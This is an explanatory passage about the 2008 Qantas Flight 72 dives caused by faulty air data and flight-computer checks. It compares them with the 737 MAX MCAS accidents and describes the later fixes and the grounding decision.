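On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was flying at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false readings. The flight computers compared readings from the three units. If one differed too much from the others, they ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second false reading arrived just as this period ended, the computers could accept it. This happened twice, and each time the computers pushed the nose down.

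The first dive threw people and objects against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain pulled back on the control stick, but for a moment the aircraft didn't respond. The false command lasted less than two seconds, and the captain then regained control. The aircraft lost less than 700 feet in the first dive and about 400 feet in the second. The pilots could not tell whether there would be a third, so they diverted to the nearest suitable airport and landed safely.

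The Qantas crew had less control than the other crews in one respect, because they couldn't override the false command while it lasted and knew of no simple switch that would prevent another. But the command ended by itself, and the aircraft lost little height. On the 737 MAX, the stabilizer stayed where MCAS had put it until the crew moved it back, and if they moved it only part of the way, MCAS could then push it further from there. The 737 MAX crews also had only a few thousand feet of height in which to work out what was wrong.

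The comparison can't separate the effects of software and altitude, since both 737 MAX aircraft had just taken off while the Airbus was cruising. The pilots, their training and the other warnings also differed. Luck also played a part, because the same Qantas unit had sent out similar false data in 2006 without causing a dive, so the flaw in the computers' checks had gone unnoticed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigated the flight, found no other dive of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours on this Airbus model and the closely related A340.

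Airbus changed how its computers checked the data. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle became too large, and never to move the stabilizer so far that the pilots couldn't counter it with the control column. Grounding the aircraft after the first crash would have been expensive for Boeing and the airlines, but regulators could have lifted the grounding as soon as the software was ready.
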